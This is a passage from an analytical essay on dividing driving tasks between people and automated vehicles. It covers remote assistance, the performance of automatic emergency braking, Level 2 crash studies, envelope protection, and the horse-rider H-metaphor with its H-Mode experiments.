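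Remote assistance passes the test because it never requires staff to notice a sudden danger unprompted. But it depends entirely on the fifth premise, because the car has to detect that it needs help. A car that classifies a closed lane as open will not ask for help, and nobody is on board to catch this silent failure. California's ban and Waymo's decision to halt its US freeway service show how serious such failures can be, even though the company reported no collisions in closed lanes.

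### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

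The preliminary account does not explain the mistake, but it shows the limits of the car's ability to reject advice, which all seven companies present as a safeguard. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist, but it cannot check an answer in the same way when it sent the question because its own software was uncertain. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the human did the analysis and the car made the decision. The decision followed from the analysis and was wrong because the analysis was false.

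A poor view makes this worse. Remote staff depend on the car's own cameras, so when glare or a dirty lens makes the image unclear to the software, they see the same unclear image. They can help interpret the scene, but they cannot supply details the cameras missed. The driver in the overtaking study had the advantage of seeing the road directly, from a different position than the sensors.

Operators could ask two people instead of one. If each is wrong once in 100 answers and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000. But two people looking at the same bad picture will tend to make the same mistake, so a second person would help least where the view is worst. It is safer to let staff answer that they cannot tell, and to treat that answer as a reason to stay stopped, because leaving too early could kill a child and waiting too long behind a bus only delays the vehicle by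 a minute.

### When the boundary moves

Any division of the task based on what machines do badly will become outdated as they improve. According to Motional's letter, about 90 percent of the company's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but by early 2026 only about 6 percent did. The company credits better lane changing and avoidance for the change. Because these figures are shares of all requests, they do not show how much the total fell, but they do show that the human was doing a different job within four years.

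Bainbridge's argument predicts trouble here, because the cases left to people become rarer and harder. Remote assistance largely avoids the problem of rarity by pooling cases from many cars. Suppose a car needs human judgement once in 100 hours of driving. Someone who drives for an hour a day would face such a case about every three months and get little practice. An adviser serving 40 cars on the road would get one every two and a half hours. If the cars improve tenfold, the operator can assign 400 to each adviser, who then stays as busy and as practised as before.

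Cars that share a pool of advisers may all need help at once, and the fewer advisers an operator keeps for ordinary days, the longer the cars will then wait. A power cut that switches off a city's traffic lights could lead hundreds of cars to request help within minutes. After such a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo said that a surge of requests had delayed its staff's answers and added to the congestion.

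In a private car, only the driver can answer the car's requests for approval. As the car learns to handle more situations by itself, it makes fewer requests, and the driver is less aware of what is going on when one arrives. A software update can also change overnight which manoeuvres need approval. A driver who is used to the car handling roundabouts may expect the same of a hired car that still needs approval for each one. If the hired car stops at the entrance and waits, the result is a delay of a few seconds and some hooting from behind. If it hands back the steering instead, the driver is again the fallback for a task they thought the car was doing.

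## A human driver with a machine as guard

A driver who only chooses the manoeuvres can still end up as the car's fallback. Carmakers can also reverse the roles and make the car the driver's fallback. The human steers and brakes for the whole trip, which takes practice and attention to the road, and the machine acts only when a crash is a second or two away. The machine therefore handles the only task that requires a rare, fast and unprompted response. Mackworth's observers missed more signals the longer they watched, but boredom doesn't affect a radar sensor's ability to detect hazards.

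Silent failures also do less damage. When a Level 2 car misses the broken-down van, its driver may have been counting on it to brake. When a guard misses the van, the driver was driving anyway. If every crash does the same harm,

harm per kilometre = e × g + f,

where e is how often the driver makes an error that would cause a crash, g is the chance that the guard fails to prevent it, and f is the harm from the guard's own mistakes, such as braking for nothing. A guard that misses half of all emergencies still cuts the harm by almost half, provided that f is small and people drive as they did before. A Level 2 system that missed half the stationary vehicles in its path would be unusable. A machine can therefore be worth having as a guard long before it is good enough to drive.

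### From detection to braking

The most common guard is automatic emergency braking. The Highway Loss Data Institute's insurance study *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) describes one version. A radar or laser sensor, supplemented by a camera on some models, monitors the distance to the vehicle ahead. Such a system can calculate the time to collision from that distance and the closing speed. If a crash looks possible, the car sounds a warning and shows a message, and it can add braking force if the driver brakes. If a crash is imminent, the car brakes by itself.

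In the debate published by de Winter and colleagues, Abbink gives the example of a car that starts to brake when the time to collision is 0.8 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car is 11 metres from a stationary vehicle at that point. Full braking on a dry road, at about 9 metres per second squared, just stops it in time. At 108 km/h, the car is 24 metres away but needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 78 km/h.

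Acting this late prevents many false alarms, because most situations that look threatening three seconds ahead resolve themselves when the other car turns off or the driver changes lanes as already intended. Moving a car 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes √(2 × 2/5) = 0.9 seconds at any speed, so until 0.9 seconds before impact the driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle. To stop in time, the car must begin full braking at least v/2a before impact, where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration, so faster cars must brake earlier. Below about 58 km/h, the guard can wait until it is too late to steer and still stop the car. Above that speed, it must either brake while the driver could still steer away or brake too late to do more than reduce the speed of the crash.

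Drivers also have little reason to rely on a system that acts late. As Abbink points out, nobody holds down the accelerator and trusts emergency braking to keep them safe. Drivers grow more confident in adaptive cruise control each time it brakes smoothly for another vehicle, but emergency braking is abrupt, and many drivers rarely or never experience it.

The warning is harder to time than the braking because the driver needs time to react to it. Warning early enough for the driver to react produces more false alarms, but a system that waits until its warnings are usually right may give them too late to help.

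### Half as many rear-end crashes

The best recent estimate of how effective emergency braking is comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government. Analysts matched nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

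The analysts did not know how far each car had been driven, so they compared how often cars hit the one ahead with how often they were hit from behind. Emergency braking should affect only the first. If cars without the system hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49 percent. The actual analysis also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

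| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| With moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| With serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The systems seem to be getting better. The reduction in all front-to-rear crashes was 45.5 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023.

This method overestimates the effect if sudden automatic braking causes some cars to be hit from behind. PARTS defends it by citing supporting comparisons based on actual mileage. The effect is also so large that a modest bias would not eliminate it.

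The benefit is much smaller for other crashes. Pedestrian emergency braking was associated with 8.5 percent fewer injury crashes in which a single vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. Lane departure warning combined with lane keeping assistance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, was associated with 5.3 percent fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Cars that also had lane centring, the steering component of partial automation, had 4.4 percent fewer of these crashes, so lane centring showed no clear added benefit.

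### Partial automation in the crash records

HLDI had reached a similar conclusion from insurance claims in 2021. According to IIHS (2024), claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8 percent lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking than for Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. For BMWs, claims were 13 percent lower with warning and emergency braking, and 25 percent lower when the cars also had adaptive cruise control. Adding Level 2 brought no significant further reduction.

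These claims covered every kind of road, including car parks, where few people use partial automation. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore studied police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states, separating motorways from roads with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour (56 km/h). The table compares Rogues with partial automation to Rogues that had only the guard for that type of crash (emergency braking or lane departure prevention).

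| Crash type | Motorways | Roads up to 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the car ahead | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Leaving the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Something about these cars or their owners other than partial automation probably explains why the cars had a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Both figures in the motorway column are also on the edge of statistical significance.

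At night, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 43 percent fewer lane departure crashes on motorways than Rogues with only lane departure prevention. Better headlights could explain only part of this difference. IIHS found that the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them, and in other research such headlights reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent. People who pay extra for partial automation may also drive more carefully, or on different roads.

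Differences in other equipment can also distort these comparisons. BMWs with adaptive cruise control used a camera as well as radar for emergency braking, and on some models this let the braking work at any speed instead of only up to 35 miles per hour. The 25 percent reduction in claims may therefore be due to better emergency braking rather than adaptive cruise control. HLDI had the same problem with Mazdas, which combine these features in packages. The Brake Report's *Mazda ADAS bundles cut crash claims up to 39%, HLDI finds* gives the reduction in property damage claims as 13 percent for the simplest package and 39 percent for the fullest, but the fuller packages also had newer versions of emergency braking.

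Road type distorts simpler comparisons even more. In 2021, US interstate highways carried 26 percent of the miles driven but had 10 percent of the crashes. A maker that compares automated motorway driving with manual driving on all roads will make its automation look safer than it is. Cicchino separated crashes by road type but had no mileage figures by road type.

Any benefit of partial automation would also be hard to detect. Only 6 percent of police-reported US crashes in 2021 happened on interstates and were of a kind that it might prevent. If drivers used it for half of their interstate miles and it prevented half of the relevant crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by 1.5 percent. Drivers have to switch partial automation on, while most leave emergency braking on all the time. One study of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, found that drivers had never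 used it in 28 percent of the cars.

These findings only partly support the reversal. They show that a machine can prevent many crashes while a human drives, but not that supervised automation is dangerous. Every Level 2 car in the comparison also had the guards, so the studies tested whether adding partial automation to them made a difference. For lane departures in BMWs, the confidence interval ran from 32 percent fewer crashes to 17 percent more, so the addition could have a worthwhile benefit or do real harm. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better or worse.

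### Protecting more than the brakes

Emergency braking is a simple case of envelope protection, in which the machine leaves the human free within safe limits and intervenes only when those limits are reached. Stephen Erlien, Susumu Fujita and Christian Gerdes, engineers at Stanford University, extended the idea to steering in a 2016 paper that defined two envelopes. One contains the motions in which the tyres keep their grip, and the other the paths that stay on the road and clear of obstacles.

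Their test car had no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, so the computer could alter the driver's command. Many times a second, it looked for a safe path that began with what the driver was doing. If it found one, it did nothing. Otherwise it chose the steering angle δ that

minimises |δ − δ(driver)|, subject to a path within both envelopes.

The system therefore did not intervene while a driver heading for an obstacle still had time to steer away. The researchers tested it with human drivers steering around obstacles on a slippery surface. On a public road, the system would also need to estimate how slippery the surface was and predict where other road users were about to go.

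Toyota planned something broader under the name Guardian. Its research institute worked on two uses of the same technology, a Chauffeur that would drive by itself and a Guardian that would protect a human driver. Gill Pratt, who led the institute, is quoted by de Winter and colleagues as arguing that the technology needed for safe self-driving cars could go into human-driven ones. In 2019 Toyota presented Guardian as a blend of human and machine control modelled on fighter jets, and said it wanted to offer it to other carmakers. No car with the full system seems to have gone on sale, so Guardian has no crash record. Toyota instead sells emergency braking, gentle braking and steering assistance, and Level 2 systems.

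The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, guards against pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from hard turns. The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then gives control back to the pilot.

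The guard intervenes slightly before the last moment at which a rescue would still work, rather than at a fixed time to impact. For a car heading towards a stationary van, that last moment comes when the time to collision falls to v/(2a), where v is the car's speed and a is its braking deceleration. At 108 km/h and full braking, this is 1.7 seconds before impact, twice as early as in Abbink's example.

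The designers wanted the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because pilots would switch off a system that made needless recoveries during low flying. In 2016 a trainee passed out in a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived faster than the speed of sound until the system pulled it out. By the early 2020s, the air force and the developers credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots.

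Counts of saves can overstate a system's benefit, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance without help. A car's guard has a harder job in other respects, because a car passes within a metre or two of things it must not brake for, while a fighter flies through mostly empty sky over ground that stays where the map shows it.

### Stationary vehicles and needless braking

Guards are weakest when a vehicle is stopped in the lane ahead, a situation that has also caused much trouble for Level 2 cars. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford's emergency braking was on but never detected the stationary Honda. Radar can return similar echoes from a stopped car, a sign and a bridge, and a system that braked for every such echo would brake constantly. Cicchino also cites earlier research in which emergency braking worked less well at high speeds and with motorcycles and trucks.

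Needless braking is dangerous too, especially in a heavy vehicle. According to *Land Line's NHTSA*, the regulator has been investigating some Freightliner trucks since 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. Some trucks stopped completely in their lane. Truckers have also reported that their trucks braked for overpass shadows and for guardrails on bends.

The dispute over the US braking standard is largely about this trade-off. The standard, issued in 2024, requires emergency braking in all new cars and light trucks. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, its main requirements are that cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h), brake for vehicles at up to 90 (145 km/h), and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The regulator estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

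To stop by itself from 100 km/h (62 mph) behind a stationary car, a vehicle must start full braking at least 1.5 seconds before it would hit the car, when an alert driver could still swerve. The industry's trade group calls the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and says the rule will frustrate drivers. The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

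On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large manufacturers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The extension is still a proposal, although some reports describe it as final. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light in the agency's preliminary tests. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and hard to square with the government's haste over driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

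The delay affects how well automatic emergency braking must work, rather than whether cars have it. Twenty manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) sold in the United States, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the commitment does not require the systems to work at the new standard's speeds or pass its night-time tests, and the remaining gains are likely to come from meeting those requirements.

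### Drivers who take more risk

People may also offset a safety gain by driving less carefully. De Winter and colleagues give the example of ships, which sailed faster through busy waters once they had radar. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers of cabs with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many crashes as drivers of cabs without them.

In the formula, this means e rises. If the guard prevents half the crashes, drivers would have to make twice as many dangerous errors to cancel the benefit. Drivers evidently don't make that many more errors of the kind that lead to rear-end crashes, because the 49 percent reduction comes from real traffic and already includes any change in behaviour. But the figure covers only rear-end crashes, so it would miss an increase in other crashes if drivers now speed more.

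Drivers probably adapt less to automatic emergency braking than to anti-lock brakes because they notice it less. A taxi driver with anti-lock brakes can feel on any wet day that the car stops well. A Guardian that smoothly corrected the car whenever its driver took a bend carelessly might make the driver more careless, so intervening late has an advantage here too.

### When driver and guard disagree

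The driver's actions sometimes conflict with the guard's. UN rules for automatic emergency braking in cars let the driver interrupt the braking with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. If the driver does nothing, the braking continues. This works well for a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone, but badly for one who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake and may cancel the braking by pressing the wrong pedal.

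De Winter argues for giving the machine more authority, at least in emergency steering. He cites a simulator study by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in which a car steered around a pedestrian. In one version the steering wheel was disconnected, so the driver could not interfere. In the others, the driver and a strong or weak motor turned the wheel together. The experimenters also made the automation steer into oncoming traffic in some trials. De Winter calculates that if the automation steered correctly in 99 percent of emergencies and into traffic in 1 percent, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions with the wheel disconnected, 55 with the strong motor and 228 with the weak one.

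This calculation covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out f. Cars spend nearly all their time outside emergencies, and a false activation that the driver cannot override may cause a crash. If drivers holding the wheel could have prevented such crashes, 45 of them for every 1,000 real emergencies would cancel the advantage over the strong motor.

An automatic system that overrides its human operator can cause a crash when it is wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. An emergency brake that acts for a second at most and then releases can do less damage than a system that keeps overriding the driver. Steering needs stricter limits than braking, since a needless swerve can put the car in front of a lorry.

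### Is it traded control?

De Winter counts automatic emergency braking as traded control, because the car takes over the brakes, acts alone and then returns them to the driver. He presents it as proof that traded control can work on the road, and notes that regulators have made it compulsory.

Abbink puts it in a separate category. In his view, it protects people in situations too fast for human control. It does not replace the driver in ordinary driving and would be no use for following a car, so its success provides little evidence about systems that do replace the driver. De Winter replies that this is a "no true Scotsman" argument, which protects a claim by declaring each counterexample irrelevant.

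De Winter has the better case on the definition. Both driver and car can brake for a stationary vehicle, and the car does so when the driver has not. Abbink's argument about speed will also weaken if the US standard makes cars start braking earlier, when an alert human could still respond. But Abbink is right about what the example implies. Level 2's problems arise because a person has to stand by for a machine, and emergency braking reverses these roles. The success of emergency braking is therefore good evidence for having machines wait for emergencies, but not for making drivers do so.

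Petermeijer, the third participant in the debate, better explains why emergency braking works. Shortly before impact, it is fairly easy to tell that a crash is coming and that hard braking is the best response, and doing nothing guarantees a bad result. These conditions are less certain to hold the earlier the guard acts and the more it is allowed to do besides brake.

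## Horse and rider as a model for driver and car

*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), a NASA report, proposed the partnership between horse and rider as a pattern for automated vehicles. Throughout the ride, the horse picks its footing and keeps clear of trees while the rider decides where to go. An emergency brake, by contrast, acts only when a crash is a second or so away. The H stands for "horse" and, secondarily, "haptic", which refers to communication through touch and force.

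Flemisch and colleagues compare a cyclist with a mounted policeman. The cyclist, hurrying through an unfamiliar park, has to stop to check the map. The policeman can look around and talk to people while crossing the same park, because his horse avoids the obstacles. The researchers wanted a vehicle that would let its driver or pilot do the same while staying aware of what the vehicle was doing. They had airliners in mind, some of which have control sticks that give pilots feedback only about their own movements, not about what the autopilot is doing.

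### Tight and loose rein

A rider signals with the reins, the legs, shifts of weight and a few words. Some signals are continuous, such as steady tension on the reins, and others are brief, such as the squeeze of both calves that starts a horse walking. The rider feels the horse's response through the hands and the seat. In *The Praxis of Horse Riding*, Zetterqvist Blokhuis describes riding uphill into a wood on a horse that pricked its ears forward and took short, hesitant steps. A rider who notices such signs can tell that the horse is uneasy before it stops or shies, whereas a Level 2 car that has failed to detect a van gives no such sign.

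A rider on a tight rein, as in dressage, controls the horse's movements directly. Loosening the rein lets the horse choose its own path while the rider does something else for a while, such as roping cattle. The rider still feels the horse move and can make small corrections or shorten the reins. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that tight and loose rein may be the ends of a continuum. If so, a rider can take back control gradually, whereas a driver who switches off lane centring gets all of the steering back at once.

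When the rider stops paying attention, the reins go slack, and the horse can tell that it is on its own. It keeps avoiding obstacles, and if it is unsure of the way, it may slow down and try to get the rider's attention. Flemisch and colleagues want a vehicle to behave similarly and to bring itself to a safe state if its operator is incapacitated.

### Where the comparison fails

| What the horse does | Vehicle equivalent | Where the two differ |
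|---|---|---|
| Avoids obstacles to protect itself | Automatic braking and steering | The car avoids only what its software recognises |
| Keeps its footing | Stability control | Little difference, since cars do this well |
| Slows down when unsure | Slowing down and alerting the driver | A slow or stopped car is a hazard on a motorway |
| Senses whether the rider is engaged | Grip sensors and cameras | Sensors can mistake an unready driver for a ready one |
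| Learns its rider's habits over years | Software that adapts to the driver | An update or a hired car can change the behaviour overnight |
| Refuses a dangerous command | Resisting or overriding the driver | The car may be wrong about the danger |

The first row matters most. A horse has its own reasons not to walk into a van, and it can avoid one without knowing what it is. Horses rarely miss a large stationary object in daylight, whereas missing such objects is a typical failure of Level 2 cars. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, overstates the point when it claims that a horse will never run into a tree, even if the rider tries to make it. Flemisch and colleagues warn that horses require vigilance even on routine rides, and they note that a running horse cannot see the ground directly in front of its feet and relies on what it saw several strides earlier.

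The policeman can look away mainly because his horse is so unlikely to hit a tree. He can feel from the horse's movements what it is about to do, but they would not warn him of a tree the horse had not seen. Likewise, a steering wheel that lets the driver feel what the automation is about to do cannot signal a van that the sensors have missed. The driver would feel the same forces as on an empty road and would still get no warning of the failure.

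Speed also makes a large difference. A horse walking at 1.7 metres per second takes about 6 seconds to reach a tree 10 metres away. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers that distance in a third of a second, and would have to respond to an obstacle 180 metres ahead to give its driver the same 6 seconds. A 1,500-kilogram car at that speed would also hit much harder, with nearly 800 times the kinetic energy of a walking horse and rider weighing 600 kilograms together. Riders do sometimes look away at a gallop, as when roping cattle, but they have practised it.

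The fear that keeps a horse away from obstacles can also make it bolt. Trainers reduce this risk by gradually exposing young horses to harmless but startling objects, such as sacks, until the horses ignore them. Flemisch and colleagues say they do not want a temperamental vehicle, but a lorry that brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge still puts its driver in a similar position to a rider whose horse has shied.

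Horses also judge who is in charge. If a rider seems inexperienced or uncertain, the horse may act on its own, especially in danger. Engineers have to decide in advance when a car may act on its own. Hesitation is a poor criterion, because a driver may hesitate for a good reason that the sensors cannot detect.

### H-Mode in aircraft

NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) turned the metaphor into a working design called H-Mode. Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues describe the 2006 aircraft version in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*. Airliner pilots use separate sets of controls for flying by hand, for the autopilot and for the flight computer. H-Mode replaces all three with an active stick, whose motors can push against the pilot's hand, and a similar lever for speed.

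On a tight rein, the pilot flies, and the automation pushes the stick towards safety only if it detects an imminent conflict, such as another aircraft. If the pilot does not resist, the aircraft turns away. A pilot with a reason to continue can push back, and the automation may then reduce its force.

On a loose rein, the automation follows a route, and the pilot can feel its commands by resting a hand on the stick. Light pressure adjusts the manoeuvre, for example by moving the touchdown point. A firm, sustained push returns the aircraft to tight rein. To go back to loose rein, the pilot first steers towards the desired manoeuvre. To enter a holding pattern, for example, the pilot points the aircraft at a marker on the display, the automation highlights the pattern, and the pilot accepts with a "yes" signal.

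The automation also needs the pilot's confirmation at important points. During a landing approach, the pilot has to confirm at a set height that it is safe to land, or the aircraft climbs away. Similarly, at the gates in Conduct-by-Wire, the car stops unless the driver approves the next step. Goodrich and colleagues also limited how far ahead the automation plans, so that the pilot has to do something regularly.

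These rules protect against a pilot who fails to respond, but less well against hazards that the automation misjudges. Goodrich and colleagues expected the human to handle those hazards, and gave the example of telling an empty bag from a chunk of concrete. If the automation mistakes the concrete for a bag, the pilot has to notice without a prompt.

In the first, exploratory user study, participants used a stick to control a simple simulated vehicle that followed another one, while also doing a second task. One of the researchers played the automation with a second stick, linked electronically to the first. Sometimes the two disagreed about a safe distance and had to negotiate by pushing on their sticks. The signals mostly matched what participants expected, which suggests that people can grasp the idea quickly. The study does not show that H-Mode makes flying safer. Goodrich and colleagues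 planned to compare H-Mode with manual flying and conventional automation, but had not yet done so.

### H-Mode in cars

In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues describe a car version with a third mode, secured rein, named after reins the rider has laid down or fastened to the saddle.

| Mode | Grip | Driver's part | Automation's part |
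|---|---|---|---|
| Tight rein | Firm | Steers and controls speed | Assists, for example with 30 percent of the steering angle |
| Loose rein | Light | Chooses manoeuvres, adjusts speed and position in the lane | Steers and controls speed |
| Secured rein | Hands off | May do something else | Drives alone, on specially certified roads |

Sensors in the stick or wheel measure how firmly the driver is holding it, and the driver can also change modes with a button. The car enters tight rein at one grip force and leaves it at another, so the driver doesn't have to hold an exact grip. During a change, arrows appear on a display and the stick vibrates faster and faster until the new mode begins. If the driver presses the tight-rein button without holding the stick, the car warns the driver and does not change modes, because otherwise nobody would be steering.

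The driver decides on most changes in the level of automation. The automation starts a change only when it cannot handle the situation, and only to a lower level. If a distracted or drowsy driver does not respond to its warnings, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Grip may be an unreliable signal. People often clench their hands when startled, so a frightened driver could take over the steering without meaning to. A drowsy driver's grip may relax, which would move the car from tight to loose rein just as the driver became less able to supervise it. The camera would then have to detect the drowsiness, and the warnings would have to alert the driver.

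The driver's and the automation's commands can also conflict. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the automation steers right, averaging their commands would send the car straight into it. Baltzer and colleagues therefore use a series of increasingly strong signals. As the car approaches the obstacle, the driver feels two ticks in the stick, then vibration and a growing counterforce. If the driver still does not act, the car disconnects the stick and brakes or swerves by itself.

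Twenty people aged 19 to 34 tried this version with a stick in a motorway simulator. After ten minutes of training, they rated the comfort of the division of control in loose rein at 6.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating for knowing which mode they were in was 5.35, but the standard deviation was 1.93, so some of them must have been much less sure. The study did not compare this version with an ordinary Level 2 system. The ratings are also opinions, and drivers can feel comfortable in a car that they trust too much.

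A later project named Vorreiter kept the idea of choosing manoeuvres by hand. Herzberger, Usai and colleagues (2022), in *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures*, had 26 people command lane changes and turns in a simulator, either by pushing or twisting the steering wheel or by swiping along its rim. The participants did this at Level 2 and at a higher level of automation, and also drove manually for comparison. In every condition, more than 75 percent of the situations ended correctly.

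The gestures caused more trouble at Level 2, because drivers also needed the wheel for steering. When someone twisted it too gently, the car registered manual steering instead of a gesture and slowly drifted into the next lane. A swipe with one hand while the other held the wheel could register as a two-handed gesture. Participants preferred driving by hand or high automation to Level 2, while those in the study by Baltzer and colleagues had been most comfortable in the middle mode. The two studies differed in their controls and questions, so they don't show whether drivers like a mode between manual and automatic driving.

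### Norman on dialogue with machines

The cognitive scientist Don Norman brought the metaphor to a wider public in a popular book on smart technology. According to *Norman's Design of Future Things* (2013), a review on the blog Learnlets, he uses horse and rider to show how a person and an aware partner can work together under close-rein or loose-rein control, and when the person needs to stay alert. The reviewer recalls a man in an Irish pub who missed the days when "the horse knew the way home".

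In *The Design of Future Things*, Norman (2007) was looking for a more natural way for people and machines to interact. In *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*, a lecture from the time he was writing the book, he criticized the existing interaction as two monologues, in which people and machines give each other commands but have no way to negotiate or clear up a misunderstanding.

In one of his examples, a friend was using adaptive cruise control in slow traffic and took an exit, forgetting that the system was on. The car accelerated to motorway speed because the road ahead was clear. It had not detected that he was leaving the motorway, and it had not reminded him of the speed he had set. A rider who turns a horse onto a side path usually feels at once if it starts to speed up, and can slow it with the reins.

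In the same lecture, Norman concluded that designers should automate a task fully or not at all, because intermediate levels of automation cause the problems. Riding a horse on a loose rein corresponds to an intermediate level. The horse metaphor is therefore compatible with his conclusion only if constant two-way communication between driver and car removes those problems, which the H-Mode studies did not test.

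### De Winter's objections

De Winter is too harsh in objecting that the horse metaphor comes with no suggestions for putting it into practice. Flemisch and colleagues recommended starting with a force-feedback stick, which resembles the reins of a cart, and H-Mode later added detailed rules for grip, warnings and changes of mode.

However, the metaphor does not settle the hardest design choices. On a tight rein, NASA's automation gives no guidance until there is a conflict, while DLR tried gentle, continuous guidance. In an emergency, NASA's pilot can push through the resistance, while the car disconnects the driver's stick. Horses both yield and refuse, so any of these designs can be called horse-like. Engineers have to choose between them by experiment, and the results would be just as useful without the metaphor.

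The second objection is that riding is difficult and dangerous. De Winter quotes Norman's remark that smooth riding takes considerable skill, and cites statistics suggesting that riding may cause more injuries and deaths than any other recreational activity. The injury figures are weak evidence against modeling a car on a horse, because riders sit high up without a seat belt on an animal that may bolt, and a car need not copy any of this. But they do illustrate the danger of a partner that acts suddenly for reasons the human cannot perceive.

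The point about skill is stronger, because Flemisch and colleagues themselves say that riding requires substantial training, and drivers are unlikely to take a long course before using a new car. But ordinary driving also takes considerable skill, and the participants who tried H-Mode learned the basics in minutes. The studies tested only whether people could learn to change modes, which is easier than learning to recognise from the feel of a stick that the automation is about to make a mistake.

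Abbink, who argues against De Winter in the same debate, defends a narrower use of the comparison. He values how horse and rider learn each other's limits through the forces between them, and applies this to a steering wheel that driver and car turn together. Used this way, the comparison does not imply that the driver can look away from the road.

### Carts, guide dogs and driving instructors

Other partnerships divide the watching differently.

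| Partnership | Who monitors whom | How they signal intent | How fast the human must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart driver and horse | The driver watches the horse and the road | Reins, voice, whip | Usually within seconds, at low speed |
| Guide dog and handler | The dog watches the path, and the handler feels what the dog does | Harness, spoken commands, stopping | Usually without hurry, because the dog stops and waits |
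| Driving instructor and learner | The instructor watches the learner and the road | Speech, gaze, movements of the controls | Sometimes within a second, at road speed |
| Level 2 driver and car | The driver watches the car and the road, and the car may watch the driver | Displays, sounds, feel of the wheel | Within seconds, often without a prompt |

A cart driver cannot feel the horse's body, so the two communicate almost entirely through the reins. In skilled driving, the driver keeps a light, elastic contact with the horse's mouth and turns by giving way with the outside rein. If the horse wants to avoid a rut, it turns its head, and the driver can allow this or tighten the rein. According to Flemisch and colleagues, most people who use carts for work just pull left or right and learn by trial and error. A useful system may therefore not need an expert driver, which is encouraging for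 carmakers. IO+ points out that although a horse can find its own way through a busy street, this never led to carriages without a coachman. The Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals at all times.

Guide dogs show that a person can depend on a partner without supervising everything it does. A blind handler cannot check the path for obstacles, so the dog has to steer around them. The handler knows the route and decides when to cross a road, usually by listening to the traffic. The dog waits at the kerb for a command, and trainers teach it to disobey a command that would take the pair in front of a car. This division works partly because stopping is nearly always safe on a pavement. If the dog misses a low branch, the handler may get a bruise, whereas a car that misses an obstacle at motorway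 speed can kill its driver.

A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has much the same job as a Level 2 driver, since both monitor the driving and correct mistakes. But instructors have trained for the job, and learners make enough mistakes to hold their attention. Instructors also get early warning, because they can see when a learner about to change lanes hasn't turned their head to check the mirror, and can speak up before touching the pedal. A Level 2 car gives fewer signs of what it has failed to detect.

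A driving instructor also stops supervising once the learner drives well, but a reliable Level 2 car requires its driver to keep supervising for years, watching for a mistake that comes once in 10,000 kilometres.

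## Steering together through a wheel that pushes back

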